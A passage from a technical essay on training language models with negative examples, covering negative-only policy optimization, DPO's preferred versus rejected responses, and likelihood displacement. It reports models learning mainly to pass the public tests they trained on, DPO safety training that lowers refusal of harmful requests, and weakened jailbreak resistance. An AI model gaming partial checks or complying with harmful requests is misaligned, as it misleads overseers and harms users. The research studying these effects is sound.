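| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20–21% | 91% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100% | 24–26% | 88–89% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 65–67% | 83–88% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles, format and domain rules | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| OlympiadBench mathematics, the model itself as checker | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

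The checks guarantee the first four figures of 100%, because a correct program passes every valid test and a correct solution to a puzzle obeys its format. Only the last row is an empirical finding about rejections. In that case, the model reread each solution and was told to reject it only for a specific error that changes the answer, and to pass it if in doubt. This made its rejections reliable (95.8% for the smaller model), but it also passed about nine in ten of the wrong answers.

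GRPO treats a pass as a success, so with such checks it rewards many wrong answers. The negative-only policy optimization of Xu and colleagues avoids this by never rewarding anything. For each problem, the current model writes *G* = 16 answers, and the check marks each one as passed or failed. If *c* answers passed, the loss for that problem is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{failed}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_i)$$

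where the last factor is the fading penalty of negative preference optimization. The model takes one step to lower this loss, then writes new answers to the next problems.

The group weight *c*/*G* changes which problems count most. Suppose each failed answer carries one unit of penalty. A problem with eight failures out of 16 then has a total weighted penalty of four units. Four or twelve failures give three units, and 16 give none. Without the weight, the problem with 16 failures would get the largest penalty.

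The method therefore learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt failed. Xu and colleagues intend this, because penalising those attempts would probably shift probability to other failures, which the next round would then penalise. GRPO also learns nothing from such a problem, because it scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all 16 answers fail, their rewards all equal the average. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) proposes using these groups by varying the penalty for each wrong answer according to the probability the model assigns it.

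Xu and colleagues trained with the partial checks and then measured results with complete ones. The table gives pass@k for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of programming problems.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0 | 41.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 22.4 | 47.6 | 62.1 |
| Negative-only policy optimization | 26.9 | 50.5 | 64.1 |

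The negative-only method did far worse than GRPO on the first try but far better with many tries. At *k* = 16, it averaged 52.9 over all five benchmarks with the smaller model and 52.1 with the larger one, compared with 48.9 and 48.3 for GRPO. Without the group weight, the larger model scored nearly three points lower, only about one point ahead of GRPO.

In their main results, Xu and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problems, though training used only the partial checks and not the full tests. Their transfer experiment is better evidence. After negative-only training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5 at *k* = 16 on three other programming benchmarks, compared with 23.7 before training and 23.3 after GRPO. GRPO seems to have taught the model mainly to pass the public tests of the problems it trained on. Among answers that passed, the share that were wrong also rose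 after GRPO and fell after negative-only training.

On OlympiadBench, where the check caught few errors, the negative-only method beat GRPO by 0.9 points with one model and lost by 0.5 with the other. Even reliable rejections help little when there are so few of them. The instability that Zhu and colleagues saw also remained. Xu and colleagues warn that entropy can run out of control in long training with mostly penalties, so they monitored it and tested the last version saved before that happened.

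Even so, with 512 tries per problem, the trained model solved 160 of the 239 CodeContests problems, including all but two of the 122 that the base model solved. Xu and colleagues describe this as a genuine expansion of what the model can do. But the base model might also be able to solve many of the 40 new problems once in several thousand tries. In that case, the penalties made rare solutions much more common, which is valuable but different from teaching the model something new.

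### Staying close to the starting point

Reinforcement learning often includes a term that keeps the model near its starting point. Zhu and colleagues left it out when training on penalties alone because they got better results without it. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues came to the opposite view in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024), which they presented at ICLR in 2025. Their method can learn from accepted responses, rejected ones or both, and they say it learns stably from rejections alone.

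The target is simple: take the reference model and delete the responses that people rejected. For one prompt, if the responses come from the reference model, training on rejections alone amounts to maximising

$$J = -\sum_{y\ \text{rejected}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term is a plain penalty, and the second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that pulls the model back towards the reference model. At the maximum, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by β, or by β − 1 if the response was rejected. When β is 1, the rejected responses have zero probability, and the others share the total in proportion to their starting probabilities. When β is below 1, there is no maximum, and the penalty drives the log-probability of the rejected responses down without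 limit.

The pull makes a large difference in the simulated crisis. Five plain penalties on the nuclear strike raised the probability of the conventional strike from 0.45 to 0.94 and nearly eliminated talks. With β at 1, the best solution to the formula removes the nuclear strike completely, but the conventional strike rises only to 0.50, and talks rise from 0.10 to 0.11. A β of 2 changes the probabilities less and leaves the nuclear strike at 0.05.

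The experiments agree well with the formula. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, learning from rejections alone required a β above about 1, and without the pull it could quickly collapse. Learning from accepted responses alone worked without the pull. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. Gemma wrote four responses to each prompt, and the two that a reward model scored lowest were marked as rejected. Rejections alone improved the model, but it learned faster from both signals. Responses were rejected only relative to the others, so many of them were probably acceptable.

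Their most striking result comes from a robot that stacks objects. When it imitated all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, it earned an average reward of 24. Labeling the good moves in some of the recordings raised this to 26, labeling the bad moves raised it to 77, and labeling both raised it to 93. The researchers say they chose the data to make this effect strong, so a gap this large may not be typical.

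However, this method does not learn entirely from negative examples, because the pull towards the reference model is a form of imitation. It rewards the model for continuing to produce what the reference model produces. The robot imitated thousands of successful attempts along with the failures. The method therefore needs a source of mostly good behaviour to copy, even though it needs no positive labels.

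The source of the penalised responses also affects stability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses training that simply reverses the sign of the reward for responses the current model did not generate. As with gradient ascent in unlearning, the penalty has no stopping point, and the model eventually breaks down. According to the paper, the usual remedies, such as stopping early, work by ignoring some or all of the negative examples.

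A model's own responses can also go out of date as training changes it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek's developers left out penalised responses that no longer fit the current model but kept all the rewarded ones. Outdated rewarded responses can also do a lot of damage, however. *CARM* (2026) tested DeepSeek's choice on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, using its own measure of fit. Accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 75.6% when poorly fitting responses of both kinds were left out, compared with 60.3% when only the penalised ones were.

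### From mathematics to conduct

Cheng extends the result of Zhu and colleagues from mathematics to conduct. The argument again relies on the idea that one can list errors but not good responses. Mathematics is odd support for that idea, since a problem usually has one right answer and any number of wrong ones. The experiments suggest that the result depends on other conditions: the model could already produce good answers fairly often, it wrote the penalised answers itself, and a check could reliably identify them as wrong.

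For conduct, the first condition often holds. A chatbot that has been through supervised fine-tuning can usually both help and refuse, so when a penalty makes a dangerous reply less likely, the model can give an acceptable one instead. This is less certain in a simulated war, where the model's next most likely choice may be another attack. The group weight would also remove the penalty on any prompt where the model always misbehaves, so those prompts, where a developer most wants a change, need demonstrations.

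Developers can meet the second condition by sampling responses from the model and labelling them, though they may have to label many to find a rare violation. When they find one, the penalty should be an efficient signal, because it applies to one of the few responses that need to change.

Reliable checks are the hardest condition to meet. A program can detect a customer's phone number in a reply, or an order to launch a missile in a simulation with a fixed list of actions. But when the context matters, as in the request about the lock, a person or another model has to judge the reply.

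A judge's rejections, like those of the labeller in the earlier example, are less reliable when violations are rare. On OlympiadBench, about half of the smaller model's answers were wrong, and the published figures imply that the checker rejected 12.5% of the wrong answers and about 0.5% of the right ones. If a judge of conduct made errors at the same rates but only 5% of responses were unacceptable, just 55% of its rejections would be correct, compared with 95.8% on OlympiadBench. With no rewards to correct the mistaken penalties, the model would probably learn to over-refuse.

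Pass@k is also the wrong measure for conduct. In programming, one success in 256 tries is useful if a full set of tests can identify it. A chatbot's users see every response, so a single bad one can do harm. A model that breaks a rule in 1% of conversations has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100. *CARM* reports a more suitable measure, worst-of-k, which counts a problem as solved only if all *k* answers are right. Most of the advantage of penalties in these experiments appeared at large *k*. On the first try, penalties did about as well as rewards in mathematics, and on CodeContests the negative-only method scored ten points below GRPO.

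## Evidence that the preferred response matters more

Training on penalties alone shows that negative examples can improve a model, but not how much the rejected response contributes in an ordinary preference pair. Pan and colleagues varied the preferred and rejected responses separately in DPO and found that the preferred response had most of the effect on the trained model.

### Five grades of response

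They started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented Llama model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and collected five responses to each. A reward model sorted these into best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows the results of training the model on different combinations of these responses. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are again length-adjusted win rates, and the other benchmarks test general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

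| Preferred | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
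| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best | The model's own | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Best | None (SFT) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

When the preferred response was always the best one, the AlpacaEval score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 across all four grades of rejected response. When the rejected response was always the worst one, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the preferred response improved. The rejected response affected the score less even though its average reward varied more, from −3.2 to −8.5, compared with −4.9 to −0.9 for the preferred response. The pattern was similar on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, where scores ranged from 19.2 to 20.9 when only the rejected response changed and from 15.2 to 20.9 when only the preferred one did.

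The difference was smaller on the other four benchmarks, where changing the preferred response moved scores by nearly three points on average and changing the rejected one moved them by just over two. So the large difference appears mainly on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the style and content of whole answers.

A better preferred response usually also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they kept the gap roughly constant, improving the preferred responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval for pairs with a large gap and 7.1 for pairs with a small one. When they kept the preferred responses and swapped in worse rejected ones, the gain was 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. The first test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the preferred responses, because keeping the gap constant means that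 the rejected responses improve too, but the second test suggests that this makes little difference.

Xiao and colleagues had found that DPO loses most of its benefit when the rejected response is nearly as good as the preferred one. These results are compatible with that finding because even the "high" responses here scored 2.3 points below the best ones on average. Once the gap is wide enough to learn from, making the rejected response even worse seems to add little.

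### What the formulas predict

Pan and colleagues also derive the model that DPO would produce if training reached its optimum. Let π<sub>w</sub> be the distribution of preferred responses in the data and π<sub>l</sub> the distribution of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently for each prompt, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

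Training favors a response if it appears more often among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. This holds whether or not people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Doubling a response's share of the rejected responses has the same effect as halving its share of the preferred ones, so the formula itself doesn't favour the preferred response. Pan and colleagues therefore also argue that changes to π<sub>l</sub> matter little if they affect only responses that are rare in π<sub>w</sub>, because the ratio for such responses is small either way.

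Suppose a model in a simulated crisis starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of four actions, and β is 1. The next table gives invented shares for one set of preferred actions and two sets of rejected ones, A and B.

| Action | Share of preferred | Share of rejected, A | Optimum with A | Share of rejected, B | Optimum with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.674 | 0.20 | 0.674 |
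| Sanctions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| Conventional strike | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Nuclear strike | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.40 | 0.011 |

The two rejected sets are very different, but the model ends up choosing talks and sanctions equally often with both. The rejected responses hardly matter for those two options, though they still matter a great deal for the two strikes.

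A second theorem covers a version of DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. When β is small, this is nearly the same as SFT on the preferred responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference model. The reason is that the penalties cancel:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

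In the lock example, the model gives the miscount a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer 0.4. If training penalises whatever the model writes, it will penalise the miscount more often, but each penalty on another reply pushes the miscount's score back up, so on average no score changes. With a small β, DPO's weighting factor *w* stays close to one half, so the effects of the penalties almost cancel out and only the reward for the preferred response remains.

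The bottom two rows of the benchmark table test this prediction. DPO with the model's own responses as the rejected ones scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, and SFT on the same preferred responses scored 35.8. The two methods were within a point of each other on the other benchmarks. On the Open Assistant prompts, DPO scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval and SFT scored 18.7. The SFT runs used a higher learning rate, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results fit the theorem well.

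However, the theorem assumes that everything the model writes is penalised, including its good answers. The penalties cancel because nobody has checked which responses are bad. In the mathematics experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a program penalised only the wrong answers, so the penalties did not cancel. The theorem shows that a model learns almost nothing from indiscriminate penalties, but it does not show how much a model learns from penalties on responses that someone has found unacceptable.

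The SFT row also contains some evidence in favour of rejected responses. On AlpacaEval, SFT on the best responses scored 35.8, nearly matching the 36.5 for DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones. But DPO was 3.2 points ahead on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, and SFT slightly lowered the model's MMLU and IFEval scores. The rejected responses may have helped the model learn what was good about the preferred ones without losing other abilities.

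Under a third theorem, about coverage, a step of DPO leaves a good response's probability unchanged if that response never appears in the preference data. Including good responses in the data is sensible advice, but the theorem relies on the assumption that training on one response has no effect on any other, which isn't true of real networks. Ren and Sutherland found that DPO also changed the probabilities of paraphrases that were not in the data. Even without such generalisation, probabilities must add up to one, so an unseen response's probability must change whenever the total for all other responses does. Taken literally, the theorem would count equally against negative examples, since penalising one dangerous reply would do nothing about a dangerous reply missing from the data.

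### A tenth of the pairs

One experiment by Pan and colleagues does not fit their conclusion well. Training on the pairs of best and low responses had given an AlpacaEval score of 34.5. When they mixed in on-policy responses for 10% of the prompts, the score rose to 39.4, higher than any in the benchmark table. Doing so for 20% gave 39.2.

The main text describes the added responses as rejected ones, but under the detailed procedure they could also become preferred ones. For each selected prompt, the starting model generated eight responses, and the reward model picked the best. If that response scored higher than the existing preferred response, it became the preferred response, and the old preferred response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better preferred responses. It is unclear how much, because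 a note on the datasets describes the preferred responses as shared across these experiments, which conflicts with the procedure.

Changing at most a tenth of the pairs added 4.9 points, while replacing every "high" rejected response with the "worst" one had added only 2.9. The source of a response may matter even when its quality makes little difference. GSM8K also rose, from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. With poor preferred responses, AlpacaEval rose only from 25.8 to 27.7, and even that may overstate the gain from mixing. The 25.8 baseline comes from pairs with "low" preferred responses, but the preferred responses in the mixed data had the same average score as the "medium" ones, which had reached 26.7 without mixing.

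Cai, Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) tested the source of the rejected responses more directly in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They kept the preferred responses fixed and changed only which model wrote the rejected ones. They first trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o, then trained them with DPO on 24,248 new problems. In each pair, the preferred program passed all its tests and the rejected one failed at least one. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on 5,000 other problems.

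| Further training | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred programs | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, the model's own failures | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| DPO, failures of the best smaller model | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

The source of the rejected programs changed scores by 2.4 to 5.8 points, although all the real rejected programs were wrong and the preferred programs were identical. Training on failures from smaller models beat plain SFT in every case, including those not shown in the table. This is good evidence that rejected responses matter, but imitation still did more, since the first round of SFT had already raised the 7B model's score by 7.7 points, from 47.9 to 55.6.

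The model's own failures were the worst choice here, whereas on-policy responses had helped in Pan and colleagues' experiment. But Pan and colleagues used the best of eight answers to general prompts, and only in a few pairs, while Cai and colleagues used failed programs in every pair. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures share too much with correct programs and are already likely under the reference model, so the contrast is small. In a separate test with the 14B model, they chose among eight failures by the same small model. Choosing less likely failures gave 63.1, compared with 61.9 for more likely ones.

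This seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, which is strongest when training penalises unlikely responses. But the less likely failures were still fairly ordinary text, with a typical token probability of about 0.6, against about 0.8 for the more likely ones. Gibberish, which is far less likely, was almost useless for the three larger models.

Cai and colleagues also tested what the models were learning from the rejected programs. For the 14B model, they paired the rejected programs with different problems, and the score fell only from 62.6 to 62.0. When they also scrambled the order of the code, the score was still 61.7, compared with 60.9 for gibberish. A model couldn't learn a particular programming mistake from scrambled code, so much of the benefit must have come from something more general, perhaps a shift away from the kind of code that small models write. Rejected responses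 can therefore help without teaching a model its limits.

### When the preferred response is bad

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) make an older argument for ensuring that preferred responses are good in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. They compare two mistakes in a preference dataset. If a good response is the rejected one, DPO makes it less likely, but the model can usually still give many other good responses. If a bad response is the preferred one, DPO makes it more likely, and the extra probability has to come from other responses, including the good ones.

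Their remedy is to filter the data during training. Before each pass, the model writes its own response to every prompt, and a reward model scores it against the preferred response in the data. If the model's own response scores higher, they discard the pair. They tested this on prompts from the HH datasets, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a mixture of original and model-written responses. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o chose the trained model's response over the starting model's 54% of the time after ordinary DPO and 63% after filtered DPO. On the harmlessness prompts, the figures were 89% and 94%.

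These gains are fairly convincing, but they can't be attributed to the preferred response alone, because discarding a bad preferred response also discards the rejected response paired with it. The argument about mistakes also depends on the task. In Di and colleagues' mathematics experiments, accuracy fell sharply when correct solutions could end up among the rejected ones. Most of those problems have only one right answer, so the model had fewer good alternatives.

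The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Japanese model, describes filtering preference pairs by both the preferred response's score and its lead over the rejected response. A judge model scores several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form the pair. For helpfulness data, the preferred response must score above 6 and lead by at least 2 points. For safety data, it needs only a score above 3 and a lead of at least 1. A safety pair can therefore include a preferred response that would be too poor for the helpfulness data.

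### Learning from weak answers

A model can learn through DPO from answers worse than its own, so the preferred response does not set a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs in which weaker models had written both responses. SFT on the preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Both methods used the same preferred responses, so the rejected ones must have made the difference.

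They then trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used. The preferred responses came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Tulu's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave an average of 63.0.

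In a simpler experiment, DPO moved a model far beyond its examples. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average, and SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. When DPO paired preferred answers that had three headings with rejected answers that also had three, the average stayed at about six. When the rejected answers had two, the average jumped to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to use more headings but had not learned a limit. No answer in the training data had anything like 81 headings, so the coverage theorem can't describe this result.

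Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier with two teachers. Training pushes the classifier towards the better teacher's answers and away from the worse one's, so its parameters move on average in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub> are the parameters of the better and worse teacher. The better teacher is closer to the truth, so the difference points partly towards the truth even if both teachers are poor. In one of their examples, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

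Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that better preferred responses still helped, but not by much once they were about as good as the model in training. A wider gap between the two responses also helped, until that effect levelled off too. Pan and colleagues saw no such levelling off on AlpacaEval. The difference in measures may explain part of the disagreement. Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, and in Pan and colleagues' table the preferred response had a smaller effect on benchmarks other than AlpacaEval.

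Later work gives some support to both sides. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took rejected solutions to mathematics problems from one small model and preferred solutions from increasingly strong models. Using stronger models for the preferred solutions hardly affected the trained model's results in mathematics, but steadily improved them in science and programming. They also tried every combination of right and wrong answers. All of them improved the mathematics score a little, from 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when a wrong answer was preferred to a right one, so gains this small are weak evidence of what the labels taught. In science, training on pairs whose rejected answer was wrong gave results about half a point better than training on pairs whose rejected answer was right.

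Pairing a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's can also fail. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that one such dataset lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. Geng and colleagues found that Tulu got worse when they trained it to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from models of 14 or 32 billion. They suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than Tulu's own that DPO trained it to avoid good behaviour.

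### Why both sets of results can hold

A model can learn to do something new from a good response, while a penalty can only shift probability among responses it can already produce. Tulu won only 12.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before training, so it had a lot to learn from better models' answers. The models that Zhu and colleagues trained on mathematics could already solve most of the problems in a few tries, and penalties made the right answers more common. Hamdan and Yuret gave much the same explanation for their results with wrong answers. The artificial tasks of Tajwar and colleagues are a partial exception. Penalties helped most in those tasks when the model rarely produced the best responses, but they were combined with good examples.

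The experiments also used different kinds of bad responses. A "worst" response in Pan and colleagues' data is the one that a reward model scored lowest. Like any rejected response, it may not break any rules. In that case, replacing a mediocre rejected response with a terrible one doesn't teach the model which responses are unacceptable.

Training a model to prefer generally better responses can even weaken its limits. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gives better answers than the 1.5-billion one, but it is also easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it should refuse. When Geng and colleagues trained Tulu to prefer the larger model's responses over the smaller one's, its average score on benchmarks of general ability rose by more than six points, but its average on three tests of jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suggest that Tulu picked up the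 larger model's weakness along with its strengths. The original Tulu preference data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, so the choice of prompts may be partly responsible.

Averages can also hide the behaviour that negative examples are supposed to change. In the table of four crisis actions, the model trained on set A of rejected responses orders a nuclear strike four times as often as the one trained on set B, though both choose talks or sanctions 94.4% of the time. A benchmark that counts peaceful choices would give them the same score and wrongly suggest that only the preferred responses matter. More examples of talks would make both kinds of strike rarer, but would not teach the model that one is much worse than the other.

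## Where the suppressed probability goes

When a penalty lowers the probability of one response, the total probability of the other responses has to rise by the same amount. In DPO, the preferred response often doesn't gain any of it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data during training, even though the loss falls.

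Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one. If a model becomes less likely to write "There are 1,000 combinations" and more likely to write "The lock has 1,000 combinations", its answer is just as good. Much displacement is probably benign, since DPO regularly improves a model's general answers even when displacement occurs. They call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses.

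### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

To find the cause, they simplified the problem to responses of one token. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then trained with DPO on a single random prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
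|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

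When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the displacement was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to tokens that meant the opposite of both. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to small models, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. This experiment shows that displacement doesn't require long responses or large datasets, and Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped SFT.

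In the crisis example, a pair made the preferred action more likely because each action had a score of its own. A language model's scores are linked. The network turns the text so far into a vector *h*, called the hidden embedding, and every token *i* has a vector *W<sub>i</sub>*. The token's score is the inner product of the two, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A DPO step moves *h* in the direction of *W<sub>w</sub>* − *W<sub>l</sub>*, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This changes the score of every token by an amount proportional to

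$$\langle W_i,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product.

Suppose these vectors have one entry, which measures agreement. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves *h* in the direction of −1 − (−2), which is +1, towards agreement. If each step moves *h* by 1, it raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the score of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 2. The next table uses invented starting probabilities.

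| Token | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

The training succeeds by DPO's measure, since "No" goes from 8.5 to 63 times as likely as "Never", but the model now mostly answers "Yes". In real models, vectors have thousands of entries, and training also changes the token vectors themselves, which helps "No". Still, subtracting the vectors of two similar tokens cancels much of what they share, including what makes both of them negative. The difference may point towards something unrelated or opposite.

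### Training a model to refuse

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a response that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

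After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Llama went from complying with about a quarter of the harmful requests to complying with two thirds. No part of the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

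The makeup of the pairs probably explains this. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was training the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never". Both refusals could lose probability while the gap between them grew, and when a prompt asks for something harmful, the obvious alternative to refusing is to comply.

Most of the rejected responses in this experiment were therefore acceptable. DPO penalised refusals because a reward model scored other refusals higher. The result is strong evidence against using relative judgements to teach a model its limits, but much weaker evidence against penalising responses that break a rule. It also shows that on-policy data doesn't prevent displacement. The models had generated all the responses themselves, and sampling twice from a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals.

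Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs in which both responses complied. Refusal rates fell in both cases. This is less surprising when both responses complied, because even the preferred response was one the model should not have given. But the preferred responses became less likely there too, so the probability presumably went to other ways of complying.

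### Measuring similarity inside the model

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It compares the hidden embeddings that the model computes while reading the two responses:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \lVert s_w \rVert^2, \qquad s_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h(x, y_{w,<k}), \quad s_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h(x, y_{l,<k})$$

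Here *h*(*x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>) is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the response. Summing these embeddings over each response gives one vector for the preferred response, *s<sub>w</sub>*, and one for the rejected response, *s<sub>l</sub>*. The score is the inner product of the two vectors minus the squared length of *s<sub>w</sub>*.

For example, if *s<sub>w</sub>* is (3, 1), its squared length is 10. A rejected response with the vector (4, 2) has an inner product of 14 with *s<sub>w</sub>*, so the CHES score is 14 − 10 = 4. A rejected response with the vector (−1, 3) has an inner product of 0, so the score is −10.

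The score is a rough balance of two effects. Rewarding the preferred response raises its probability and, to a lesser extent, that of responses with similar embeddings. Penalising the rejected response lowers the probability of similar responses, which may include the preferred one. When the two are similar enough, the penalty can lower the preferred response's probability more than the reward raises it. Razin and colleagues derive the formula by treating the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. They then replace a set of varying weights with 1, because most of those weights were positive in practice.

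Despite these simplifications, the CHES score predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model with DPO on each set. Preferred responses became more likely after training on low-scoring pairs, but they lost more probability as the scores in a set rose. The pattern held for three models and for a second dataset. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

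### When a near miss is worth the risk

Near misses are informative because they resemble acceptable responses, but similarity can also make DPO lower the probability of both responses in a pair. A near miss resembles an acceptable response in wording, whereas CHES measures how similar the model's embeddings of the two responses are, and a pair can be similar in one way without the other. Two refusals may share few words and still have similar embeddings. Two replies about opening a lock may have nearly the same wording but different embeddings if a phrase in one reveals that the lock belongs to someone else. Edit distance failed to predict the drop in probability, which suggests that similar wording alone does not cause it.

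The way a developer writes a near miss matters too. The CHES formula can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle s_w,\; s_l - s_w \rangle$$

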